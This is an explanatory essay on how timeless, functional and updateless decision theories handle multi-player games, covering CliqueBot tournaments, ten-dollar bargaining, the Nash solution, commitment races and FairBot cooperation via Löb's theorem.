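CliqueBots exploit pairs of TDT agents exactly as DefectBots do, but when three CliqueBots meet, they have 6 children each. They therefore outbreed DefectBots in every mixture, by 4z² children. In every mixture without DefectBots, they also outbreed TDT agents, by at least 0.875 children.

TDT agents can be ahead for a while when all three kinds are present. In a population of 70% DefectBots, 25% TDT agents and 5% CliqueBots, TDT agents average about 2.63 children, CliqueBots 2.39 and DefectBots 2.38. TDT agents beat CliqueBots in about a fifth of all possible mixtures, though the answer key calls this region tiny. TDT agents have the most children there, so their share rises towards one half, where their advantage disappears. CliqueBots keep gaining on DefectBots throughout and eventually replace both other kinds.

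CliqueBots can be beaten. A commenter pointed out that two versions can exist, each cooperating only with copies of itself. No strategy can win against both, because whichever version starts with a large enough majority will keep it.

### What the agents wanted and what the tournament scored

Several readers noticed that the tournament judges agents by a utility function other than the one they use to decide, and one wrote that agents will look stupid when judged this way. The tournament scores each kind by its share of the population, but the agents want children of their own, and a DefectBot's children don't lower their utility. Another reader complained that this scoring treats the game as zero-sum, when the whole point of a Prisoner's Dilemma is that it isn't. When someone suggested that TDT agents would do better as CliqueBots, a reply compared this to saying that they would make more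 paperclips if they became paperclip maximizers.

Two TDT agents again play with a DefectBot. If the TDT agents cooperate, they have 3 children each and the DefectBot has 8. If they defect, each player has 2. Cooperating gives each TDT agent the extra child it wants, but then only 6 of the 14 children are TDT agents, compared with 4 of 6 if they defect.

In the follow-up post *Consequentialism Need Not Be Nearsighted*, orthonormal confirms this kind of explanation but emphasizes time. The puzzle judged TDT by its long-term success, while the agents cared only about their immediate children. Agents that also cared about distant descendants would cooperate only when both other players were TDT agents. Under this stricter rule, DefectBots always have 2 children and TDT agents average 2 + 4p², so the TDT agents displace the DefectBots and end up with nearly 6 children each.

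Refusing to cooperate beside a DefectBot isn't always the quickest way to gain ground, though. The table shows how many more children the average TDT agent has than the average DefectBot under each rule:

| Share of TDT agents | Cooperate with at least one other TDT agent | Cooperate only with two |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | +0.16 | +0.04 |
| 25% | +0.25 | +0.25 |
| 50% | 0 | +1.00 |
| 75% | −0.75 | +2.25 |

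When TDT agents are rare, they seldom meet in threes, so the stricter rule gives them few chances to cooperate. Agents that wanted their share to rise as fast as possible would cooperate alongside DefectBots until TDT agents made up a quarter of the population, then stop. But unlike the original rule, the stricter rule keeps TDT agents ahead of DefectBots whatever their share of the population.

Under the stricter rule, neither TDT agents nor CliqueBots have an advantage over the other beyond their numbers. With no DefectBots left, TDT agents average 2 + 4y² children and CliqueBots 2 + 4z², so whichever kind is more numerous tends to win. orthonormal adds that a TDT agent could also cooperate with agents using other suitable decision theories, whereas CliqueBots defect against all of them and so do worse in a more mixed population.

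One commenter on the answer key thought shortsightedness was only half the explanation. Even an agent that counts all its descendants would prefer a million and one of them in a minority to a million in a majority, though the minority would count as a loss in the tournament. In the last round, agents that count descendants would cooperate alongside a DefectBot, because cooperating gives them 3 descendants instead of 2 and there are no later rounds to consider. Agents that value their kind's share of the population would still refuse to cooperate if they already made up more than a quarter of a large population. orthonormal concedes that the long-term argument weakens if the agents expect the game to end soon or care much less about later generations.

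The puzzle also requires that the children become players. If Omega handed out utility instead, as the follow-up post notes, the original rule would be best in the long run too. The DefectBot would then receive 8 units of utility, but this would create no new DefectBots for other agents to meet later.

### Schwarz's proposal in the tournament

The tournament can also test Schwarz's idea of changing what agents want. Suppose that CDT agents care about every other player's children with a weight of 0.5. Cooperating is worth 3 to them (half of the 6 children they give away) and defecting is worth 2, so they always cooperate. If they are a share p of the population and the rest are DefectBots, they average 6p children and the DefectBots average 2 + 6p. Their share therefore shrinks whatever the value of p, while selfish TDT agents would at least have kept half the population.

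But if they care only about their own kind, cooperating is again worth 3 when they play with two relatives, so they cooperate. When they play with one relative and a DefectBot, cooperating is worth only 1.5, less than the 2 from defecting, so they defect. They now play exactly like CliqueBots and win, without any logical nodes. Caring more about relatives would hurt them. If they valued a relative's child as much as their own, cooperating would be worth 3 even with one relative and a DefectBot, so they would cooperate and end up at half the population, like the selfish TDT agents.

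This supports Schwarz if the question is how to design agents that will spread, and it explains why orthonormal had to exclude concern for relatives. But it doesn't show that the selfish TDT agents chose badly, because cooperating beside a DefectBot brought each of them 3 children instead of 2, and their utility function didn't include their share of the population.

A new utility function can also affect the dependence term. If every TDT agent comes to value its kind's share, the old table still applies. For two of them beside a DefectBot, "cooperate" leads to 3, 3 and 8 children and "defect" to 2 each. But if only one of the pair changes, its selfish neighbour reads its code, sees that it will defect, and can no longer treat it as a copy. Cooperating would now leave the neighbour with no children instead of 3, so it defects too. The problem lacks full separation because one agent's desires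 have changed what the other's cooperation would lead to.

### Does the population depend on the choice?

All these calculations assume that a selfish TDT agent takes the mixture of players as given. The commenter Douglas Knight objected that it shouldn't. Omega plays the rounds one after another, so the rule that TDT agents follow in early rounds affects whom later TDT agents meet. An agent choosing the output of a computation that all TDT agents share should take this into account, even if it wants only its own children.

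At any fixed share p, the original rule gives a TDT agent 2p(1 − p) more children than the stricter rule. But the original rule leads to a population that is half DefectBots, where a TDT agent averages 3.5 children. Under the stricter rule, it averages more than 3.5 once TDT agents make up about 61% of the population. An agent that is likely to play late in the game could therefore have more children of its own by refusing to cooperate when another player is a DefectBot.

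orthonormal recognized the similarity to Parfit's Hitchhiker, where the choice also affects the chooser's situation, and conceded that the simple calculation wasn't enough. It remained unclear whether agents in the first round would reason this way, because no earlier round could have improved the population for them. If they didn't, agents in later rounds might not either.

Even if they did, they wouldn't be trying to spread. Another commenter suggested that selfish TDT agents in a population of CooperateBots might want to stay rare. A TDT agent that meets two CooperateBots can defect and have 8 children, while three TDT agents who meet have only 6 each. orthonormal doubted that TDT agents could both arrange such meetings and exploit them.

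## Unequal players, bargaining and opponents who read your code

The TDT agents in the tournament could treat one another as copies because they all faced the same problem. An agent that meets a player with different goals or a different way of reasoning has to predict how that player will respond. If the other player can read the agent's code, the response may depend on the agent's reasoning as well as its choice.

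### Dividing ten dollars

In 2010, a LessWrong commenter described a bargaining game in which two programs read each other's source code and each outputs a whole number. If the numbers add up to 10 or less, each program gets its own number in dollars. Otherwise, neither gets anything.

Two copies of a TDT agent both ask for 5 in this game, because setting their shared output to n gives each of them n dollars if n is 5 or less, and nothing if it is more. If one of them instead plays against a program whose only instruction is to output 9, nothing the agent does can change that number, so it seems to do best by asking for 1.

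The commenter pointed out that an algorithm that adapts in this way isn't a best reply to itself. Someone who expects to meet the adaptive program does better by entering the program that always asks for 9:

| | Other player adapts | Other player always asks for 9 |
|---|---|---|
| Adapt | 5, 5 | 1, 9 |
| Always ask for 9 | 9, 1 | 0, 0 |

If both players make this switch, they ask for 18 dollars between them and get nothing. Suppose programs meet at random in a large population and the more successful kind spreads. If a share q of them always ask for 9, they average 9 − 9q dollars and the adaptive programs average 5 − 4q. These averages are equal when q is 0.8, where everyone averages 1.80 dollars, down from 5 when q is 0. A program that cooperates in the Prisoner's Dilemma only with exact copies of itself doesn't have this weakness, because if one copy is replaced, the other defects.

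Another commenter wasn't sure that asking for 1 is a mistake. Suppose a paperclip maximizer left the "9" program there because it predicted that the agent would give in. Then the program is there partly because of how the agent responds, so the agent shouldn't give in. If the program is there for some unrelated reason, asking for 5 won't make it go away and only loses the agent a dollar. The commenter couldn't formalize this argument, but it seems right that the best answer to a demand depends on where the demand came from.

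When the opponent has read the agent's code and deliberately demanded 9 dollars, the bypass test shows a route from the agent's utility function to the outcome. The opponent demands 9 because the agent prefers one dollar to nothing. If the agent found any share below 4 dollars so insulting that it preferred nothing, the opponent would demand only 6. The route runs through the answers the agent would give to demands it never receives. Those answers are outputs of other computations, because a different demand is a different input.

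An agent could try to prevent this by choosing a single plan that covers its answers to all possible demands. Surgery on the plan would then account for the opponent's reaction. But the opponent can also choose a plan, and each player wants the other to choose in response to its own plan.

### The Nash bargaining solution

TDT has no rule for dividing money between players who don't share a logical node. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard rule from game theory, picks the division that maximizes the product of the players' gains, where a gain is the utility a player gets beyond what they would have with no agreement. A participant in the 2010 discussion hoped to turn Nash's work into a kind of utility maximization for programs like these, but hadn't managed it. Another suggested treating the pair as a new agent that maximizes the sum of the logarithms of its members' gains, which picks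 the same division as the Nash solution.

Suppose Mary and Norman are dividing the 10 dollars, this time to the cent, and get nothing if they disagree. If both value every dollar equally and Mary's share is x, the product is x × (10 − x). It is highest when x is 5, so they split the money evenly. If Mary instead has square-root utility, the product is:

√x × (10 − x)

This is highest when 10 − x = 2x, which gives Mary about 3.33 dollars and Norman about 6.67. In whole dollars, she would get 3 and he would get 7.

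Mary does worse because she has more to fear from a breakdown. Suppose she is holding out for 5 dollars and Norman for 6.67. Mary would accept at most an 18% risk of ending up with nothing rather than settle for 3.33. Norman would accept up to a 25% risk rather than settle for 5, so he can hold out longer.

If Norman follows Nash's rule, Mary's utility function affects his demand without going through her output. Asking for 5 dollars gets her 5 dollars if she values every dollar equally, but nothing if she has square-root utility, because Norman then asks for 6.67. The best number for her to name therefore changes with her utility function, which makes this a grade 3 problem.

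### Unequal prisoners

Nesov raised a similar doubt about the Prisoner's Dilemma in the 2011 exchange. He thought TDT agents perhaps shouldn't always cooperate with one another, and should sometimes settle on a different mixture of cooperating and defecting on the Pareto frontier, where no player could do better without another doing worse. orthonormal took him to mean that an agent in a stronger bargaining position might extract further concessions, or at least that nobody could yet prove it wouldn't.

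The unequal game between Mary and Norman, in which mutual cooperation is worth 5 to him but only 2 to her, shows what such a concession could look like. Suppose they agree that Norman will always cooperate and Mary will defect with probability m. Mary then averages 2 + 4m and Norman averages 5 − 5m. Subtracting the 1 they would each get from mutual defection, the product of their gains is:

(1 + 4m) × (4 − 5m)

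Plain mutual cooperation, with m at 0, gives a product of 4. The product is highest, at about 5.5, when m is 0.275. Under the Nash solution, then, Mary defects more than a quarter of the time. Norman puts up with this because he still averages about 3.6. The same calculation for other values of mutual cooperation gives:

| Mary's utility for mutual cooperation | How often Mary defects | Mary's average | Norman's average |
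|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | never | 5 | 5 |
| 4 | never | 4 | 5 |
| 3 | 7% | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 27.5% | 3.1 | 3.6 |

Plain mutual cooperation still works when the differences between the players are small, but not when they are large. The route that bypasses Mary's output is the same as in the division of the money. Norman has to know how little she gains from mutual cooperation before he can know how much defection to tolerate. TDT's formula doesn't require either of them to use Nash's rule, and a different rule would give different numbers.

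### Submitting an AI

In the comments on *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Wei Dai described a game in which TDT seems to lose to CDT. Omega provides two AIs that follow TDT and can't modify themselves. One wants paperclips and the other wants staples. You design a third AI, and these two read its source code. Omega then picks two of the three at random to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma with the usual payoffs. Neither player knows which of the other two it is facing.

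Suppose you submit a CDT agent. Each of Omega's two TDT agents has an even chance of facing the other or yours. If it cooperates, the other TDT agent does too, but yours defects, so cooperating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5. If it defects, either opponent defects too, so defecting is worth 1. Omega's agents therefore cooperate, and yours gets 6 when it plays. If you submit a TDT agent instead, everyone cooperates and yours gets 5. It seems you should submit a CDT agent whichever theory you follow yourself.

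Dai added that if you had to play in person and could modify yourself, you would want to stop following TDT. This was a challenge to Yudkowsky's claim that TDT is reflectively consistent, which means that an agent following it would have no wish to rewrite itself to follow something else. Yudkowsky replied that the game lies outside the problems he had made this claim for, because the same decision has different results for different algorithms:

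| Your AI | Payoff if it cooperates | Payoff if it defects |
|---|---|---|
| Shares a logical node with Omega's AIs | 5 | 1 |
| Chooses independently of them | 5 | 6 |

If you submit a CDT agent, the bypass test shows no route from its utility function to the other players' choices. Omega's AIs do better by cooperating whatever your AI wants. Even if an unusual utility function makes your AI cooperate, they get 5 by cooperating and 3.5 by defecting. The route that bypasses the decision starts at your AI's decision theory instead. If you submit a TDT agent, its utility function also matters to the other players, as Mary's did to Norman. An agent that cared much less about mutual cooperation might not share a node with Omega's AIs, and could then defect and get 6.

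Yudkowsky also asked how Omega's AIs came to follow TDT if the sensible thing is always to submit a CDT agent. Designers who reason alike face a Prisoner's Dilemma of their own, since three who all reasoned as Dai suggests would submit CDT agents and get 1 each.

Yudkowsky then wondered whether Omega's AIs might defect whenever someone submits a CDT agent, to discourage people from doing so. Carrying out this threat would reduce the AIs' own payoff from 2.5 to 1. But a designer who foresaw it would expect 1 from a CDT agent and 5 from a TDT agent, and so would submit the TDT agent. The designer could likewise resolve to submit a CDT agent whatever Omega's AIs threaten. Yudkowsky had no answer to this, and listed who acts first in a timeless negotiation as an open problem.

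### A few CDT agents in a large population

In Dai's game, Omega has to build the players and arrange the meeting. *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (Dai, 2023) describes a more natural version, in which a few CDT agents live among many TDT agents and nobody can tell them apart. The agents meet in random pairs to play a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma.

Let p be the share of TDT agents. As long as they cooperate, they average 5p and the CDT agents average 6p + (1 − p) = 5p + 1, so CDT agents are ahead by 1 at every value of p. If each agent's payoff were its number of offspring, the share of TDT agents would fall to one fifth, where the chance of meeting another TDT agent is too low for cooperation to be worthwhile. From then on everyone would defect and get 1. In the three-player tournament, TDT agents could keep half the population because they could read one another's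 code.

One commenter on Dai's post didn't think this was a serious problem for TDT, arguing that it always helps if other people think their choices depend on yours when you know they don't. The commenter compared this to being the only person who can cheat without getting caught. Another suggested that the advantage comes from belonging to a minority. If 99% of a population of similar agents were in blue rooms and 1% in red rooms, the red-room agents could perhaps agree to defect while the majority went on cooperating. But the comparison isn't quite symmetrical, because a few TDT agents among many CDT agents would gain nothing, as the CDT agents would defect against them.

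Yudkowsky (2016), in *99LDT x 1CDT oneshot PD tournament as arguable counterexample*, considers a one-shot Prisoner's Dilemma tournament between 99 agents that follow logical decision theory (LDT), a family that includes TDT and its successors, and one that follows CDT. He defends LDT by arguing that an agent with a slightly different version of it, whose choices weren't correlated with the others', would do as well as the CDT agent here and better in Newcomb's problem. He concludes that the CDT agent's advantage doesn't come from CDT itself.

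His other argument is that the tournament is unfair to LDT. Imagine that Omega bombed an orphanage two days ago if LDT's output today is to pick up a 20-dollar bill in the street. An LDT agent leaves the money alone. A CDT agent takes it and thinks the LDT agent is foolish, because Omega has already left and anyone could take the bill. But taking it has a terrible consequence for the LDT agent and none for the CDT agent. Similarly, 98 players in the tournament will copy the LDT agent's choice, but they would not copy the choice of a CDT agent in its place.

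Yudkowsky concedes part of the point, though. Supporters of LDT had claimed that it does well on every problem that is fair to CDT, and on others too. The orphanage is technically a counterexample, since a CDT agent would consider it fair. He also admits that the tournament seems like a natural situation, of exactly the kind CDT is good for. This concession is significant because strangers who can't read each other's code are much more common than Predictors.

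### Who moves first?

In the 2009 discussion, Dai proposed that the logical order of moves depends on who can simulate whom, not on who acts first in time. Suppose Alice can work out what Bob will do, but Bob can't work out what she will do. Bob then moves first logically, because he can count on Alice to respond to whatever he chooses, while she has to take his choice as given.

Moving second is a disadvantage in the game of Chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and each can dare (keep going) or swerve. Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, use these payoffs:

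| | Other driver dares | Other driver swerves |
|---|---|---|
| Dare | −9, −9 | 5, 1 |
| Swerve | 1, 5 | 3, 3 |

A driver who throws the steering wheel out of the window, in full view of the other, can expect a payoff of 5. Under Dai's rule, the driver who is worse at simulating the other gets this advantage. Yudkowsky thought this couldn't be right, because a rational agent should never regret having more computing power when it could simply leave some unused. He suspected that, since both players want to move first, neither would manage it. (Moving second isn't always worse. As others pointed out, it helps in rock-paper-scissors, and sometimes in haggling over a price.)

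The contributor cousin_it gave a sharper example in the comments on *Another attempt to explain UDT*, a post about Dai's updateless decision theory (UDT). Two superintelligences playing the ten-dollar game would presumably take 5 dollars each. But a human playing against a superintelligence can ask for 9, knowing that it will predict this and settle for 1. One commenter replied that the example turns the human into a rock with "9" written on it, so the result isn't surprising. Thirteen years later, another answered that the human isn't a rock, having chosen 9 by reasoning about how the superintelligence would respond.

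Yudkowsky had made much the same point to Dai in 2009. A piece of cardboard with "defect" written on it does go first, because it can't respond to anything. But someone who submits the cardboard because they expect TDT agents to cooperate with it is responding to those agents, and is only assuming they get to go first.

The superintelligence could ignore what it has worked out about the human's demand. UDT agents already follow the plan that looked best before they observed anything, and this would extend that rule to the results of their own calculations. Dai's 2023 post lists how to do this as an unsolved problem, along with the general difficulty of game theory for such agents. He was no longer sure that UDT was on the right track.

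A commenter on that post argued that every theory loses to some rocks. Any sensible theory swerves in Chicken against a rock that always dares. If an ideal theory gave a single answer in every game, two agents following it would do equally well against each other, which means at most 3 each with the payoffs above. The rock would get 5 against the same agent. Dai replied that his puzzle was different because a rock isn't a decision theory, whereas a CDT agent can have a good reason to keep following CDT.

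### Commitment races

If committing first is worth so much, agents have a reason to hurry. Kokotajlo (2019), in *The Commitment Races problem*, considers agents that choose only by expected consequences, regardless of how their options came about. Such agents give in to credible threats and threaten anyone they expect to give in. Each therefore wants to commit before it learns what the others have committed to. As a group they would do better to think for longer first, but an agent that stops to think may discover a commitment that it then has to yield to.

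In Chicken, the bypass test finds a route from the agent's utility function to the opponent's choice. The opponent commits to daring because the agent would rather swerve and get 1 than crash and get −9. If the agent preferred crashing to swerving, the opponent would have no reason to commit, because doing so would lead to a crash.

Kokotajlo's worst case is a pair of AIs that have each resolved to punish bullies but disagree about what bullying is. One objects to anyone who demands more than their share under the Nash solution. The other uses the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution, which gives both players the same fraction of the most they could gain. When Mary has square-root utility, this rule gives her about $3.82 of the $10 and Norman $6.18. If Norman commits to his Nash share of $6.67 and Mary to her Kalai–Smorodinsky share of $3.82, their demands exceed the $10 by $0.49 and both get nothing.

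The same thing can happen without any disagreement about fairness. In *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni (2026) imagines two AIs that can each bind a successor to demand 60% of some resource. If each needs time to verify what the other has done, both may lock in the demand before they find out. DiGiovanni also suggests, more speculatively, that advanced AIs might make their commitments depend on the beliefs and decision theory behind the other side's commitment. An agent would then have to consider how its reasons, as well as its demand, looked to the other player.

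Players who can sign a binding agreement may still fail to agree on one. Sauerberg and Oesterheld suggest tossing a coin in Chicken to decide who dares and who swerves, which gives each driver an average payoff of 3. But if each driver expects the other to swerve anyway, each expects a payoff of 5 without the agreement, so neither will sign. Asking them what they expect may not help, since both have a reason to claim that they will dare.

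In a later exchange with Kokotajlo, Yudkowsky argued that only agents who respond foolishly to commitments get into these races. Suppose Yudkowsky thinks 5 of the 10 dollars is a fair share, but the other player demands 6 and threatens to leave both with nothing otherwise. He would agree with a probability slightly below 5/6, so that demanding 6 brings a little less than 5 on average. For a demand of 9, the probability would be slightly below 5/9. A program that followed this rule in the ten-dollar game would be a best reply to itself, because replacing one copy with a program that always asks for 9 would no longer earn more.

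The rule still needs an idea of what is fair. If Norman demands his Nash share of 6.67 and Mary thinks 5 is fair, she should agree slightly less than 75% of the time. They would then get nothing in about a quarter of such games, although neither was trying to exploit the other. Another participant objected that exploiters could also commit to ignoring their victims' responses, for the same reason that the victims commit to resisting.

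Kokotajlo accepted that agents who deserve to be called "rational" would probably handle these situations well, but he wasn't confident that the AIs people actually build would. In the discussion of *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024), the post's author suspected that updateless agents might do worse on average in complex environments, partly because they would fail to coordinate more often. Dai, who had worked on the problem since 2009, said he didn't know how to turn Yudkowsky's answer for one game into a general decision theory, even informally. Yudkowsky agreed that there was a basic difficulty he couldn't resolve. He had been describing properties that a solution would need, but he couldn't derive one from first principles.

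## Later methods that take every player's payoffs as input

Several less ambitious methods for handling multiple players start from the whole game, with all the players' payoffs or source code, and use it to work out what would follow from each choice. They do not try to fill in the dependence term before the players' preferences are known. They differ mainly in where they get their information about dependence.

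### Functional decision theory

Functional decision theory (FDT), the successor to TDT, stays closest to the original. Yudkowsky and Soares have the agent choose the act *a* that gives the highest value of:

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a))

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| E | The expected value |
| V | The utility of the outcome |
| P | The agent's probabilities for every variable in its model, including V |
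| G | A graph of how changing one variable would change the others |
| x | What the agent has observed |
| FDT(P, G, x) | The logical node, standing for the output of this very formula |

The arrows in G represent what Yudkowsky and Soares call subjunctive dependence. Two physical systems that compute the same function both depend on it in this sense, however far apart they are. Ordinary causal dependence is a special case. For example, a scribe in Paris who copies down what a calculator displays would have written something else if the display had been different. But if the calculators in Paris and Tokyo are both pink by coincidence, their colours don't depend on each other, because buying a green one in Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

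The decision function takes only P, G and x as inputs, but it includes the agent's utilities because P contains V, which the agent calculates from the outcome using its utility function. The smoking lesion problem makes this explicit. An agent that can't tell whether it has the lesion that causes a love of smoking doesn't know whether smoking is worth 1,000 to it or −1. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore draw two logical nodes, one for each utility function, and the lesion determines which of them controls the act. Setting the smoking-lover's node to "smoke" makes a difference only if the agent has the lesion, so if the probability of that is p, smoking is better by p × 1,000.

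The same rule gives Mary and Norman separate nodes when mutual cooperation is worth 2 to her and 5 to him, and nothing in the formula connects those nodes. An FDT agent cooperates with an exact twin, but in the unequal game its choice depends entirely on the connections someone has already drawn in G.

One player's utilities can change the best choice for all the others. In one example, ten people can each spend 1,000 dollars to vote, and each receives 1,000,000 dollars if all ten vote. If they all follow FDT and know that they reason alike, they vote, and each ends up 999,000 dollars better off. If one of them would instead receive only 500 dollars, she stays at home whatever the others do, so the other nine would each lose 1,000 dollars by voting. Their own utilities are the same as before, but they need to know hers to draw the graph correctly.

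A second player doesn't always cause this problem. Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can start a program that will publish a damaging secret unless the victim pays 1,000 dollars. Publication would cost the victim 1,000,000 dollars and would hurt the blackmailer too, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay. Suppose she wrongly predicts payment 0.09% of the time. A victim who would pay always receives the threat and loses 1,000 dollars, while one who would refuse loses 900 dollars on average, so an FDT agent refuses. If publication were twice as bad for the victim, refusing would cost 1,800 dollars on average and the agent would pay. The probability of receiving the threat would still be 100% for "pay" and 0.09% for "refuse", so the problem has full separation even though the blackmailer has goals of her own.

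Yudkowsky and Soares prefer a version of FDT in which the agent chooses a whole policy, meaning an act for every observation it might make. As far as they can tell, this matters only in some problems with several agents. This version still has FDT's main weakness, which is that nobody knows how to construct G. Pearl showed how to infer causal arrows from observation and experiment, but there is no equivalent method for the other kinds of subjunctive dependence. Yudkowsky and Soares call this perhaps the largest open problem in the study of FDT.

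### Preferences about how programs run

The updateless theory doesn't need a graph. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, describes the agent as an algorithm S that receives a string X, containing all its memories and observations, and returns a string Y. The physical universe is a program that runs S. The choice of Y affects how every program that calls S with input X continues to run. It also affects programs that call a different algorithm with the same outputs, or one that returns only the first bit of S's output.

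The agent may not know which program is its universe, so it has preferences about a whole list of them. Let E₁, E₂ and so on be the ways these programs might run. The agent returns the Y that gives the highest value of:

Σ P_Y(E₁, E₂, …) · U(E₁, E₂, …)

The utility function U appears in this formula only as a multiplier of a probability, so the formula has formal separation, as TDT's does. P_Y is the probability that the programs run in these ways if S returns Y. It comes from Dai's "mathematical intuition" module, which somehow estimates the consequences of each possible output.

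TDT's graph has the advantage that someone who disagrees with a conclusion can inspect it and point to the arrow that shouldn't be there, as Drescher did with the digit of pi. Dai's module has nothing to inspect between the source code and the final probabilities, but it doesn't have to represent every kind of mathematical dependence with arrows.

Dai's method also moves some of the agent's uncertainty into its preferences. In his example, known as counterfactual mugging, a fair coin has landed heads and Omega asks the agent for 100 dollars. Had it landed tails, Omega would have given the agent 10,000 dollars, but only if it predicted that the agent would pay on heads. The agent starts with 100 dollars and gives each way the coin could land a weight of one half. If Omega predicts perfectly, the sums are:

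Pay: 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = 5,050

Refuse: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = 100

The updateless agent pays, even though it has seen that the coin landed heads. A TDT agent refuses, because the coin isn't downstream of its decision and it has already raised the probability of heads to 1. In Dai's theory, the weights of one half belong to the description of what the agent wants, so looking at the coin doesn't change them. Anyone who compares a TDT analysis with an updateless one line by line should expect to find these halves in different places. (Dai notes that preferences split neatly into weights and utilities only if what the agent wants in one program doesn't depend on what happens in another.)

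In a Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy, the universe calls S twice with the same input. Returning "cooperate" is worth 5 and returning "defect" is worth 1, so the agent cooperates. Against any other opponent, the agent's choice depends on the module. A commenter on the post imagined two people who each write an AI for a single Prisoner's Dilemma and keep the source code hidden. If the designers would defect themselves, they would apparently want their AIs to defect too, which would mean adding an exception to the algorithm. The commenter tentatively suggested an AI that does whatever its creator would have wanted, an approach someone else nicknamed "pass the buck" decision theory.

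The main failure is that the module is a placeholder. Dai acknowledges that both reasoning under mathematical uncertainty and translating a person's preferences about the world into preferences about programs are unsolved problems. Because of the second problem, the utility side of the formula isn't easy to fill in either.

### Replacing intuition with proofs

Soares and Fallenstein's *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings* considers two ways to make updateless decision theory precise, one using a graph and the other a search for proofs. Whoever draws the graph has to recognize every occurrence of the agent's algorithm, even if the other player has disguised it or written it in a different programming language. If an opponent copies the agent 80% of the time and does the opposite otherwise, the graph needs an extra node for the source of randomness.

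One of their examples shows that knowing a predictor's accuracy may not be enough to draw the graph. An AI is in a Prisoner's Dilemma with its programmers, who can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate. If they do whatever they expect the AI to do, the two sides' moves match with probability 0.9, and with the usual payoffs the AI's expected payoff is 4.5 if it cooperates and 1.5 if it defects. But if the programmers would defect regardless of their prediction, the AI gets nothing by cooperating. The AI therefore has to know what the programmers want, or at least how they would use their prediction.

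The alternative method takes a complete description of the environment and of the agent's algorithm. It goes through the outcomes from best to worst and, for each one, looks for an act that provably leads to it. The agent performs the first such act it finds. Against a copy in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the search goes as follows:

1. The best outcome is worth 6. There is no proof that cooperating leads to it, and none that defecting does, because a copy would defect as well.
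2. The next outcome is worth 5. There is a proof that if the agent cooperates, its copy does too and the agent gets 5.
3. The agent cooperates.

The proof identifies the copy without anyone labeling it. The utility function determines the order of the list, so only the ranking of outcomes matters. The utility function is also part of the algorithm that the proofs are about. An agent with different goals would search in a different order and might have different facts to prove about itself.

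This method can recommend the wrong act when it evaluates another algorithm. Suppose the acts "high", "medium" and "low" lead to outcomes worth 3, 2 and 1, and the algorithm always chooses "low". We can then prove that the algorithm doesn't choose "medium". Since a false statement implies anything, we can also prove that if it chooses "medium", the outcome is worth 3. If the search tries "medium" before "high", it recommends "medium".

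An agent examining its own algorithm avoids this problem. If it could prove that it won't perform some act, it could also prove that the act leads to the best outcome. It would then perform that act, contradicting the proof, unless it had already found another act leading to the best outcome. The agent therefore gets the best outcome it can prove attainable. But the method requires an idealized machine that can always tell whether a proof exists, and it doesn't work when the results of an act are only probable. Proofs may also be unavailable when other players are searching for proofs about the agent.

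### TDT as a program that reads its opponent

LessWrong contributors have also tried to write TDT as a program for games in which the players can read each other's code. The program receives the opponent's code and both players' payoffs. A simple version considers only two fixed strategies, always cooperating and always defecting. It calculates how the opponent would respond to each, then plays the one that does better. This is enough to take one box in Newcomb's problem, but it fails in a Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy of itself. Each program calculates that the other would defect against either fixed strategy, so it gives "cooperate" a value of 0 and "defect" a value of 1, and both defect.

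A better version evaluates every rule for responding to the opponent's choice. With two choices, there are four rules. The table shows how each rule would do against a copy of X.

| Rule | What the copy does | Payoff to the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | Defects | 0 |
| Always defect | Defects | 1 |
| Do the same as the opponent | Cooperates | 5 |
| Do the opposite of the opponent | Defects | 0 |

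The last two rules are like small versions of Newcomb's Predictor, because they must forecast the opponent's choice before responding. A copy of X facing "do the same" gets 5 by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so it cooperates. Facing "do the opposite", it gets 0 by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so it defects.

X selects "do the same", then runs a sanity check. The search has shown that Y would cooperate with a simple rule, but not that Y will cooperate with X. X therefore tries to prove that it would get at least 5 from Y, cooperating if it succeeds and defecting otherwise. Without this check, an opponent could cooperate with the simple rule, defect against X and collect 6.

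The middle column of the table gives the dependence term for each of the four rules. This term depends on Y's utilities but not X's, because the rules are the same whoever considers them. X's utilities start to affect Y's behaviour at the sanity check, where Y has to work out which rule X will select before deciding how to treat X. X selects the rule that gives it the highest payoff.

Programs of this kind can fail, mainly when two of them seek different deals. In Chicken, with the payoffs used earlier, each finds that "always dare" is the best rule, because the other would swerve and it would get 5. Each then checks whether the other will swerve. Two copies of the same program can't act differently, so both checks fail. They reach no deal and miss the 3 each would have got if both had swerved.

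### Cooperation by Löb's theorem

The sanity check seems to create an endless loop, because X tries to prove what Y will do while Y tries to prove what X will do. A theorem by the logician Martin Löb shows how to avoid this loop. If a formal system is strong enough to reason about its own proofs, and it can prove "if there is a proof of S, then S is true", then it can also prove S.

A simpler program than X, called FairBot, shows how this works. It cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate, and otherwise defects. If Mary and Norman each submit a FairBot, the two programs may be written quite differently.

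1. Let S be the statement that both programs cooperate.
2. Suppose there is a proof of S. Mary's program can then prove that Norman's cooperates, so it cooperates. Norman's program cooperates for the same reason, and S is true.
3. This argument uses only facts about the two programs, so the formal system can carry it out. The system therefore proves "if there is a proof of S, then S is true".
4. By Löb's theorem, the system proves S.
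5. Both programs find the proof, and both cooperate.

Step 2 only assumes that there is a proof, but step 4 establishes that there really is one. (A program that can search forever may never make a move if no proof exists. One solution is to limit the length of the proofs it considers, with a limit high enough to include this one.)

The proof depends on the programs' code, not on anyone's goals. If mutual cooperation is worth 2 to Mary instead of 5, every step remains valid and both programs still cooperate. Under the Nash bargaining solution, the same change led Mary to defect more than a quarter of the time.

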